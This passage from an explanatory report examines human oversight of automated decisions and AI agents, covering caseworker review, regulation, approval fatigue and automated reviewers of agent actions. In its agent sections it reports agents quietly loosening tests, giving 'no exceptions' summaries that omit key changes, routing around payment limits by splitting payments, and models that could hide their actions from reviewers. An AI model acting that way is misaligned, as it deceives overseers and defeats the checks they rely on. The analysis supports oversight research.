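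The Bank of England recorded that, by the June meeting, members were observing that firms rely widely on humans in the loop even though this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested making more use of wargaming, in which people simulate failures to see how a system responds. One working group proposed a procedure for when an AI system's outputs stop matching expectations: identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand. For the misread payslips, the signal might be a rise in refusals where the system's income figure is exactly double the claimant's, and the control might be to put those refusals on hold.

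The minutes are useful evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they contain no data on how often human review fails. Members spoke without attribution and not on behalf of their employers, many of which would save money if regulators expected fewer human approvals.

Members also said that errors shared by several firms may spread slowly and become visible only when someone compares the firms. This applies beyond finance. If ten benefits agencies bought the same system and each wrongly refused two households a week because of the same rare document, each agency might miss the pattern. An auditor or regulator who saw all ten logs would have 20 cases a week to investigate.

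### A senior manager who answers for it

British financial regulation also holds individual managers accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, the most senior people in a firm need regulators' approval for their roles, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can take action against a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

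This rule uses governance records to create accountability, which works against the moral crumple zone. The firm has to write down who is responsible before anything goes wrong, so an inquiry does not have to start with whoever was nearest to the screen. The responsible person can also hire more reviewers or stop using the system. If the benefits agency had a similar rule, the director's statement might include the caseload, and it would be much harder to blame a caseworker for having four and a half minutes per claim.

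AI makes it less obvious which responsibilities belong in which senior manager's statement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that firms must designate senior managers for activities involving AI. But another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that many people may be involved in approving an AI tool and keeping it working. Regulators have maintained that no new senior role for AI is necessary, so at many firms the responsibility probably falls to the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology. That person may know whether a lending system is working as designed, while the head of lending decides how much to rely on it. If their statements do not make clear who is responsible for the human reviewers, each could reasonably think the other is.

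Regulators do not plan to write AI rules specifically for finance, so firms have to work out what governance they need from the existing rules. In October 2026 the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which includes an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, presents the examples as help in applying the existing framework. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that they explain little about what regulators expect.

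### General standards

Organisations outside finance can use general standards for managing AI. The best known are the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The European quality-management standard, EN 18286, took legal effect in October 2026.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act |
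| Relevant contents | An inventory of AI systems, defined roles for human oversight, and responsibility for switching off a system that does not perform as intended | An AI policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by top management | A quality management system, including records and a framework of staff responsibilities |
| What compliance brings | No certificate | A certificate, after an outside audit | A presumption that the provider meets the Act's quality-management duty |

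All of them cover much the same topics as the FSB's practices and focus mainly on how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation considerable freedom to choose its own objectives, whereas EN 18286 serves the aims of the AI Act, which include protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Even a genuine certificate can therefore leave the agency's main question unanswered. The FSB describes the audit behind ISO/IEC 42001 as a layer of independent validation, and it gives a buyer some reason to think a vendor is well organised. But the auditors assess the vendor's management system, not how many misread payslips the agency's caseworkers catch. EN 18286 also applies to the vendor, so the agency would still have to organise its own supervision. The FSB makes a related complaint about the documents suppliers publish on their models, which may describe how a system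 was built without explaining how a financial firm can use it safely.

### What governance demands of a supervisor

A caseworker could decide every claim correctly and still be a poor supervisor from the director's point of view, if nobody else could learn from the work. Governance requires that the supervisor:

- knows the limits on the system's use, and whom to tell when it exceeds them;
- records overrides with reasons specific enough for someone else to sort and count;
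- reports patterns as well as correcting individual cases;
- has written authority to block an output, and can quickly reach someone with authority to stop the whole system;
- accepts independent checks, including of decisions that nobody has complained about.

Some of these demands take time. Writing a one-minute note on each of 10,000 claims would take 167 hours a week, the full working time of four or five caseworkers. Writing notes only on the 1,050 overrides would take less than 18 hours, but it would leave no record of why caseworkers approved the rest.

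Records can satisfy an auditor without preventing any harm. An auditor can easily check that a policy exists, that a committee met and that every file contains a reason, but it is much harder to check whether the caseworker thought about the claim. An agency under pressure will tend to spend its effort on whatever the auditor looks at. It might even let the AI draft the caseworkers' reasons, in which case the log would be complete and well written but contain none of the caseworkers' own thinking.

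Even accurate records are useless if nobody reviews them. Before the crash in Tempe, for example, Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos of its test-car operators.

This is a strong objection to audits that only check paperwork, but records are still useful. Without a log, the agency could not have found the 520 households, and the NTSB could not have reconstructed what Uber's car and operator did. Records are most valuable when someone can test them against something the agency did not write. An auditor could have experts decide 300 approved refusals again from the original documents, and phone some of the claimants to ask what the file left out. If none of the 300 were wrong, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%, a conclusion that finding a signed form in every file would not support.

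## Where the three requirements conflict

The benefits agency wants one caseworker to satisfy the claimant, the engineer and the director, but meeting the three requirements means doing different and sometimes opposite things.

| | Accountability | Reliability | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Enough to make the decision the caseworker's own | Only where an override is likely to be right | Within limits that the agency sets |
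| Information | The evidence and reasons in this case | Facts the AI lacks, and how often it is wrong | Patterns across many cases |
| Time | Enough to form a view and explain it | Most for the claims where errors are likely or costly | Enough to record and report, within the budget |
| Independence | From pressure to approve | From the AI's answer and other reviewers' mistakes | From the team that runs the system |
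| Number of people | One, whom a tribunal can identify | As many as remove more errors than they add | Several, with separate roles |
| Records | The caseworker's own reasons | Whether each decision was right | A uniform log that others can count and audit |

Some of these differences are harmless. A caseworker can write a reason in their own words for the tribunal, then spend a few extra seconds picking a category for an analyst to count. Other differences force the agency to give something up.

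### Answering for a decision and getting it right

Caseworkers can answer for a refusal only if they were free to decide otherwise, but that freedom also lets them add errors. In the earlier calculation, caseworkers supervising the system that is wrong on 2% of claims added 370 wrong decisions a week. The agency could prevent most of these by telling them to override the system only on very strong evidence. A caseworker who obeyed would approve some refusals they doubted. At the tribunal they would have to say, "I thought the claimant was probably eligible, but the system's record is better than mine." That answer would be honest, but the claimant was hoping to question the person who made the decision, and the caseworker had deferred to the system.

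A caseworker who may override any proposal has the same discretion whether they override ten proposals out of 500 or 50. Accountability and reliability are therefore compatible as long as caseworkers can tell which proposals are wrong. If they are no more likely to doubt wrong proposals than correct ones, most of their overrides of an accurate system will make decisions worse. They would then be most accurate if they never used the discretion that makes them accountable.

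Fear of blame can distort decisions too, and the direction depends on who complains. Claimants appeal against wrong refusals but rarely against overpayments. A caseworker who answers only to the tribunal therefore has a reason to override doubtful refusals, while one who answers only to auditors looking for overpayments has a reason to let them stand. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla give reasons to expect that accountability could make managers rely on an algorithm either more or less. Managers may follow it more closely if they think the people they answer to will value its objectivity. But accountability also makes people examine advice more critically, and people tend to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's.

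Having to answer for a decision might make people more careful, and psychologists have tested this with simulated flights. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes a typical set-up in which students watched a map and some gauges while an automated aid told them when to act. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average. Almost a quarter followed all six.

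In a flight simulation experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), these participants checked the aid's advice more and made better decisions than those who were not accountable.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

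Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that contained deliberate errors. They told one group that it was legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards. This group did not check the dashboard more than a control group did. Another group, which read a warning that such systems make errors, checked it more than the control group.

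*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier studies of accountability in people's work with automation. Wilkins added a test in which 40 participants played a computer simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but this may have been because the second group thought the session didn't count.

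Holding reviewers accountable therefore seems an unreliable way to make them more accurate, although these experiments show little sign that it does harm. Explaining how people go wrong with automation may work better. In another of Skitka's experiments, students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they *must* verify each instruction had no significant effect. None of the training helped them notice problems that the aid did not flag.

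How an agency holds people to account may also matter. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know who their audience will be. People who know what their audience wants can provide it. To make following the system no safer for caseworkers than overriding it, the benefits agency could tell them in advance that a changing panel will review a random sample of their decisions, both approvals and overrides, and judge each by the evidence in the file at the time.

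### Many reviewers and nobody who decided

Suppose a caseworker approves a wrong refusal, a colleague confirms it, and a quality team that rereads one decision in 50 never sees it. The caseworker can truthfully tell the tribunal that a colleague was going to check the claim, the colleague can truthfully say that the caseworker had already approved the refusal, and the quality team can truthfully point to its sampling rate. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it.

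The same reasoning can make everyone less careful beforehand. Skitka cites work by Harkins and Szymanski, who found that people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

Skitka also tested the effect directly, with 48 students flying the simulator alone and 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. Adding a second person did not significantly change how many wrong instructions the students followed or how many unannounced problems they missed. This is even less help than the earlier arithmetic suggested for two caseworkers whose misses are correlated at 0.5. However, the paired students shared a screen and an automated aid, and only the pilot could press the buttons.

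Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight may often need several people, each with explicitly assigned tasks and responsibilities. In their hospital example, one radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for a particular patient, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the AI's performance. With the tasks divided this way, investigators would know whom to question about each one.

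If one caseworker checks only income and another checks only housing costs, it is clear who missed a misread payslip, but only one person could have caught it. Two people can catch the same error only if they both check the same thing. The agency could have each of them record a decision before seeing the other's, and name one of them to make the final decision and explain it. This would take twice the reviewing time, but the log would show what each person thought and who decided.

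### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The more time a caseworker spends on one claim, the less they have for the others. The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of what can happen when there are many claims. Its PxDx program compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that the company accepts for it. This simple matching is much less sophisticated than modern AI, but the company's doctors had the same job as the agency's caseworkers. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

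ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Ten-minute reviews would have taken 50,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 160 doctors. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

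Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from receiving care.

Cost helps explain why a company might want such fast reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to its list, and expected this to produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each claim properly would therefore probably have cost more than it saved. Cigna had previously paid for all of these tests without review, so the realistic alternative to a very quick denial was automatic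 payment rather than a careful review.

Cigna kept monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled. These showed managers how fast the doctors worked, but not how often they were wrong. Patients were unlikely to supply the missing information, because Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never reach anyone who could question the doctor.

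Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected some of their claims but left a narrow opening for the case to continue. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the reviews were lawful.

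Cigna's other reviews were less extreme. A later ProPublica report, which the campaign group PNHP republished, describes company dashboards that listed four minutes for approving a treatment in advance and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Doctors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that such conditions lead reviewers to accept the system's output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, because questioning it seems more trouble than it is worth.

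The benefits agency could avoid such haste by paying claims without review when its system recommends full payment, and having caseworkers review only proposed refusals and reductions. If these made up a fifth of the 10,000 weekly claims, 20 caseworkers could spend 22.5 minutes on each instead of 4.5. But nobody would check for overpayments before the money went out.

### Can careful review still save time?

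For some AI systems, the problem may be deeper than a shortage of staff. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, write about British police forces, which are under pressure to save time with general-purpose AI, meaning large language models that can attempt almost any task someone describes to them. They argue that these savings are incompatible with careful human review:

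1. A narrow AI tool, such as one that scores the similarity of two faces, leaves the officer to add context that the tool lacks. The officer does not have to repeat the tool's work.
2. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis that the officer would have written, such as a summary of intelligence reports.
3. To find an error in this analysis, the officer must already know the correct one or work it out.
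4. An officer who already knows it does not need the model, and one who works it out has done the job that the model was supposed to do.
5. Therefore, the model saves time only to the extent that officers relax their review.

Relins and Birks call the hope of having both "incoherent". They recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have good evidence of how it behaves there.

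The third step is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A caseworker might need half an hour to find the one invoice in a builder's folder that puts income over the limit. If the AI points to that invoice, the caseworker might confirm it in a minute.

Suppose that a task takes *d* minutes to do and *c* minutes to check properly, and that the reviewer rejects and redoes a share *r* of the AI's outputs. Ignoring the time the AI itself takes, it saves an average of

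*d* − *c* − *rd*

minutes per task. If a task takes 60 minutes to do and 20 to check, and the reviewer redoes 10% of the outputs, the saving is 34 minutes. Careful review is therefore compatible with saving time whenever *c* is less than (1 − *r*)*d*.

The trial of g-AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, partly supports each side. Doctors saved time by reviewing its drafts, and could check a patient's details against the transcript. But to judge a diagnosis, a doctor has to think through the case, which is the problem Relins and Birks describe.

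Relins and Birks also give a reason to distrust checks that take little effort. They cite a test by Rein in which AI-written computer code that passed automatic checks was often still unfit for use. Such checks may also miss omissions. A caseworker can quickly confirm that every sentence in a summary matches the file, but has to read the whole file to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important. Reading the whole file might still save time overall, since a caseworker who spends 40 minutes reading no longer has to spend another 20 writing the summary.

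Their argument is strongest for open-ended judgements, such as whether a child is at risk, where checking properly takes about as long as doing the work. For other tasks, it is a useful warning about ambitious promises. An agency that budgets for an 80% saving leaves at most a fifth of the original time for checking and redoing work combined, whether or not anyone has tested if that is enough.

Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can solve the problem by saving careful review for high-stakes uses. A summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to investigate a risk to a child. This objection applies less to the agency's plan to review only refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise. The agency would find it harder to decide which of the AI's internal summaries need the same careful review.

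### Outsiders and insiders

An independent reviewer has less reason to defend the original decision but usually knows less about the case. If a local factory pays its workers every four weeks, an experienced caseworker would know this, while an outsider might mistake the unusual payslips for errors. But the caseworker also shares the training, targets and blind spots of the colleague whose work they are checking.

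Independence can be worth more than skill. In the earlier arithmetic, a second caseworker caught only 120 of the 400 wrong proposals that an equally skilled colleague had missed, because their misses were correlated. An outsider who catches only 40% of errors, but whose misses are independent, would catch 160. The outsider does better than the colleague as long as they catch more than 30% of errors. (This leaves out wrong overrides, and someone who doesn't know about the factory would probably make more of those.)

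One of the PxDx denials shows how an outside reviewer can help correct a company's decision. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found that the test was necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

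The outside reviewer did not know van Terheyden but could decide from the record. Much of the knowledge that gives insiders an advantage can be recorded, if one person has time to write it down and another has time to read it. The decision still came seven months after the test, and van Terheyden, himself a doctor, was unusually well equipped to persist. A single case also can't show that outside reviewers are generally more accurate.

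The agency could let its own caseworkers decide claims and have outsiders recheck a sample. The outsiders would first form a provisional view from the file, then phone the caseworker about anything odd, such as the factory's payslips. Over time, they would learn more about local employers but might also grow friendly with the staff. A firm's risk office faces the same difficulty with the departments it challenges. Rotating the outsiders limits this problem, but each new group has to learn about the factory again.

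### Better alarms and poorer explanations

Automated monitoring can improve accuracy while reducing people's understanding of what they are doing. Skitka compared 40 students who had an automated aid with 40 who had only a map and gauges. Each student had to deal with 100 events over eight short flights.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
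| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made students more accurate overall, so an engineer would want to keep it. But when it was silent, they missed many problems that the group without it caught by watching the gauges. Students who thought the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to miss more of these problems and to follow more wrong instructions.

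Skitka did not ask the students to explain their actions, but a student who pressed a button because of the aid's instruction, without looking at the gauge, could have given no other reason. The agency's caseworkers could be in a similar position if a second program checked each proposed refusal and held the suspicious ones. The agency would send out fewer wrong refusals, but a caseworker might start to treat the lack of a flag as proof that a refusal was right, which would be a poor explanation to give the tribunal.

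Asking the AI to write the explanation doesn't solve this. As Relins and Birks point out, a reviewer cannot tell whether the AI's stated reasons are the real ones.

A better design is for the program to point to facts that a caseworker can check. A caseworker who sees the alert "this payslip covers two months" can open the payslip, confirm the dates and repeat the reason to the tribunal. She can't do that with a risk score of 0.87. If the most accurate alerts depend on patterns too complicated to explain, the agency could use them to send claims to a caseworker, but never as grounds for refusing a claim. The caseworker would then have to find a reason for refusal in the file or pay the claim, so some ineligible claimants would receive money.

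### What more money would not fix

If the agency had unlimited money and staff, it could spend an hour on every claim, so speed and attention would no longer conflict. Independence and familiarity would conflict much less too, because outsiders could study each case for as long as they needed.

Other conflicts depend more on design. An agency can add reviewers without losing track of who decided, give caseworkers alerts they can explain, and stop penalising overrides more than approvals. These changes all take resources, but extra staff alone would not achieve them.

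Two conflicts are logical, so even a well-funded, well-designed agency would face them. When caseworkers are less accurate than the system and cannot tell when it is wrong, decisions cannot both depend on their judgement and be as accurate as possible. When the most accurate method uses patterns that nobody can put into words, nobody can fully explain to a claimant why it led to a refusal.

Neither applies to the misread payslip, which a caseworker can spot and explain. The agency would have to test which kinds of claim they apply to, and then choose between fewer errors and better answers. More evidence might not settle that choice, because the engineer and the claimant could agree on every error rate and still want different things.

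## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can review

A caseworker at the benefits agency reviews one proposed decision at a time. An AI agent carries out a whole task through many actions, such as opening files, changing records and sending messages. Suppose the agency also uses an agent to pay its suppliers. It handles 400 invoices a week and takes about 25 actions on each, or about 10,000 a week. It can process a day's 80 invoices in 20 minutes.

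Approving every action would take longer than paying the invoices by hand. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would need about 83 hours a week, while a clerk who spent ten minutes on each invoice would need 67.

### One invoice, from inbox to bank

A fraudster emails the agency, posing as the firm that services its printers, and says the firm has changed banks. The next day the real firm sends an invoice for £6,000.

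| What happens | When a person could step in | What that person would see |
|---|---|---|
| The agency gives the agent access to its inbox, supplier records and bank account | Before the agent starts, by limiting what it may change or pay | A list of permissions |
| The agent reads the email and updates the firm's account number | Before the change takes effect | The old and new numbers, and the email |
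| It matches the invoice to an order and a delivery note | While it works | Three documents that agree |
| It pays the invoice | Before the money leaves | A known supplier, the right amount and an account that matches the record |
| It writes a daily summary | Afterwards | "80 invoices paid, no exceptions" |
| The real firm asks where its money is | Weeks later | The log, if the agency kept one |

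The person who sees the change of account has the best chance of catching the fraud, if they phone the firm instead of just rereading the email. By the time the payment comes up for approval, everything matches, because the agent is checking the account against a record that it altered itself. Paying a known supplier the right amount is normally harmless, and does harm here only because the agent changed the supplier's account details the day before.

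*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analyses one action at a time, following it through seven stages: permission, action, trace (the record of what happened), checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Even if the invoice agent's trace recorded every click, its permissions were too broad, since it could both change bank details and send money, and its validation was not independent. The printer firm never dealt with the agent and may not know how to challenge what it did. The checkpoint also needs to come before the payment, because one that comes afterwards "records consent too late".

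Shi and DiFranzo also reviewed 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards a reader could clearly identify. They found clear descriptions of the agent's tools in 40 documents and its traces in 37, but of where checkpoints were placed in only six, independent validation in four, recovery in two and a way to contest an action in one. They chose the documents by hand, one person did most of the classification, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish. The counts are therefore better evidence of what developers write about than of which safeguards they build.

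The clerk who runs the payment agent wants the invoices paid by Friday, but is also responsible for stopping the agent if something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this double role as typical of agents. Users pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to.

The clerk may also rely mainly on the agent's own report, and a report of "no exceptions" leaves out the changed account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies similar unannounced decisions in software work, such as replacing a strict test with a looser one. Evidence of these decisions is usually in the record, but scattered across messages, files and tool output. When eight AI models searched the records of real sessions for decisions that users had later objected to, the best scores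 were only about 0.5 to 0.6 out of 1. An AI that reads the log for the clerk would therefore help but miss a lot.

Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the reasoning an agent displays, or give up on reading it, because there is too much of it.

People may not realise what they are missing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes a failure that caused a visible error. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, or misread the evidence when they had it. The fraudulent payment is a hidden defect because the clerk's screen shows no error.

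### How often people approve

When an agent asks for permission repeatedly, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Some of the best data on it come from companies that sell coding agents.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), reported 97%. As with caseworkers who rarely override, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

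An experiment in the August post is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran, whatever they answered.)

| Who reviewed the dangerous command | Caught |
|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
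| Anthropic's automated check | 89% |

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so having both review every command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. There is reason to expect real users to do better than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. The experiment also measured only missed dangers, not how often the check blocks something harmless. According to Anthropic's earlier post, the check did somewhat less well in real incidents, missing 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Still, approving every command would have to catch far more than one in seven dangers to be a good safeguard.

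The same users reject 39% of the *plans* that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections are surely about taste, but people can judge a plan as a whole, whereas a single command may be hard to judge without seeing the 20 before it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

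That is plausible, but people who interrupt an agent aren't necessarily catching a harmful action. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, in which case experienced users would seem to have gained more trust than they did.

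*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Codex would have stopped to ask the user about 720 of them. A second AI system reviewed those 720 instead. It approved 713 and refused seven, and only three of the seven refusals ended with a question to a person.

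Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent requests for approval can make an agent less safe, because frustrated users switch off its restrictions or approve things they don't understand. If so, the realistic alternative to automated review is often no review rather than careful human review. They also caution that testers misled the automated reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

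### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think that the trouble goes deeper than too many requests. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Supervising an agent takes knowledge of the task, critical judgement and an awareness of what the agent is doing.
2. People keep these abilities by using them, and the agent takes over the work that would exercise them.
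3. The agent also produces more than anyone can follow, so people resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.
4. Because the agent rarely needs correcting, attention drifts and approval becomes automatic.
5. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, they reward whatever is easy to approve, which weakens supervision further.

Much of this extends Bainbridge's old point about operators losing their skills, but the fifth step is the most distinctive. If the clerk approves short, confident summaries fastest, an agent trained on those approvals will tend to produce short, confident summaries, whether or not an account number changed that morning. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't measure it.

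The fourth step has the best support. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is consistent with fatigue. A clerk may recover from fatigue after a break, but not from forgetting how to check an invoice. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of AI use, users' own reports and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The colonoscopy studies discussed earlier had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill at all. Supervising agents therefore seems to wear down attention and may also wear down skill.

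They sort their remedies into six groups, shown here with examples for the invoice office.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The clerk records a view on a changed account before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential steps, and shows related actions together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant a false invoice to see whether the clerk catches it |
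| Training and exercises | The clerk pays some invoices by hand every week |
| Workload and scheduling | The clerk takes compulsory breaks and rotates to other work |
| Role design | Someone who gains nothing from prompt payment does the approving |

The evidence for these proposals is uneven. For example, making people judge first did not help overall in the heart-sounds experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. Remedies that still work when the clerk's judgement is poor, such as breaks, separate roles and planted errors, are probably more promising.

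Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that reading explanations takes the same attention that agents wear down, and that no interface can stop a clerk from being exhausted.

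The last objection is that human oversight will become obsolete once developers can reliably make AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences would pass their weakened judgement on to the AI. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop oversight altogether, but it is less effective against the suggestion that another AI should do most of the checking. Their remedies include automated checks and "guardian agents", and Anthropic's experiment suggests that these could matter more than any change the agency makes to the clerk's working day.

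### Regulators and companies change their position

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". Her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), covers agents that trade in financial markets and agents that shop and pay on a customer's behalf. Breeden says the Bank's existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that better governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. For payments, she asks how customers can securely consent to a series of transactions, and who is liable if one is wrong.

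Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough. So far it is only a signal, and in October the FCA was still publishing examples of how firms could apply current rules.

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president in Amazon's security division, compares people approving agents' actions to nurses who hear false alarms for weeks and eventually miss a real one. Brandwine says reviewers start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Google Cloud's chief operating officer has also described a move to cyber defence that AI leads and humans oversee.

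Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the log records which person it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, even though they never approved the script. Amazon also limits each agent's access and prohibits some destructive actions. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof, since an agent that lacks permission for one route may look for another. For example, the invoice agent, forbidden to pay more than £10,000 at once, might settle an £18,000 bill in two payments of £9,000.

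These companies have an interest in the outcome. Amazon sells agents, including a recruiter that interviews job applicants with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. An agent that keeps stopping for approval is harder to sell. But Breeden has no agents to sell, and the fall in testers' vigilance supports the same conclusion.

### What remains of each requirement

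An agency that stops approving each action has to rely on limits, checkpoints at a few chosen steps, alerts and later review. Developers already supervise agents in much this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found four kinds of supervision: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. OpenAI (2026) describes similar supervision of its own coding agents, with restricted access, human approval for some actions and records for explaining what an agent did.

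**Accountability** remains only in part. The agency can still answer to the printer firm, and a log can show who deployed the agent. But no person decided to pay this invoice into this account, so nobody can give their own reasons for the payment. People can explain only why they gave the agent the power to make it.

The log should also name whoever chose the agent's permissions. If a junior clerk started the agent with permissions that the finance director had chosen, a log that named only the clerk would recreate the moral crumple zone one step earlier. The director should answer for the permissions, and the clerk only for how they used the agent. Accountability also requires a way for the printer firm to complain without access to the agency's systems, the safeguard that Shi and DiFranzo found least often.

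Reliability could improve if limits and automated checks catch more than a tired clerk would, but this depends heavily on timing. The agent pays four invoices a minute, so if someone takes ten minutes to answer an alert, 40 more payments will have gone out. At £2,000 each, that is £80,000. Holding every payment for two hours would stop any from going out in that time, and would barely affect suppliers who are used to waiting 30 days. A limit on payments to recently changed accounts would work even if nobody answered the alert.

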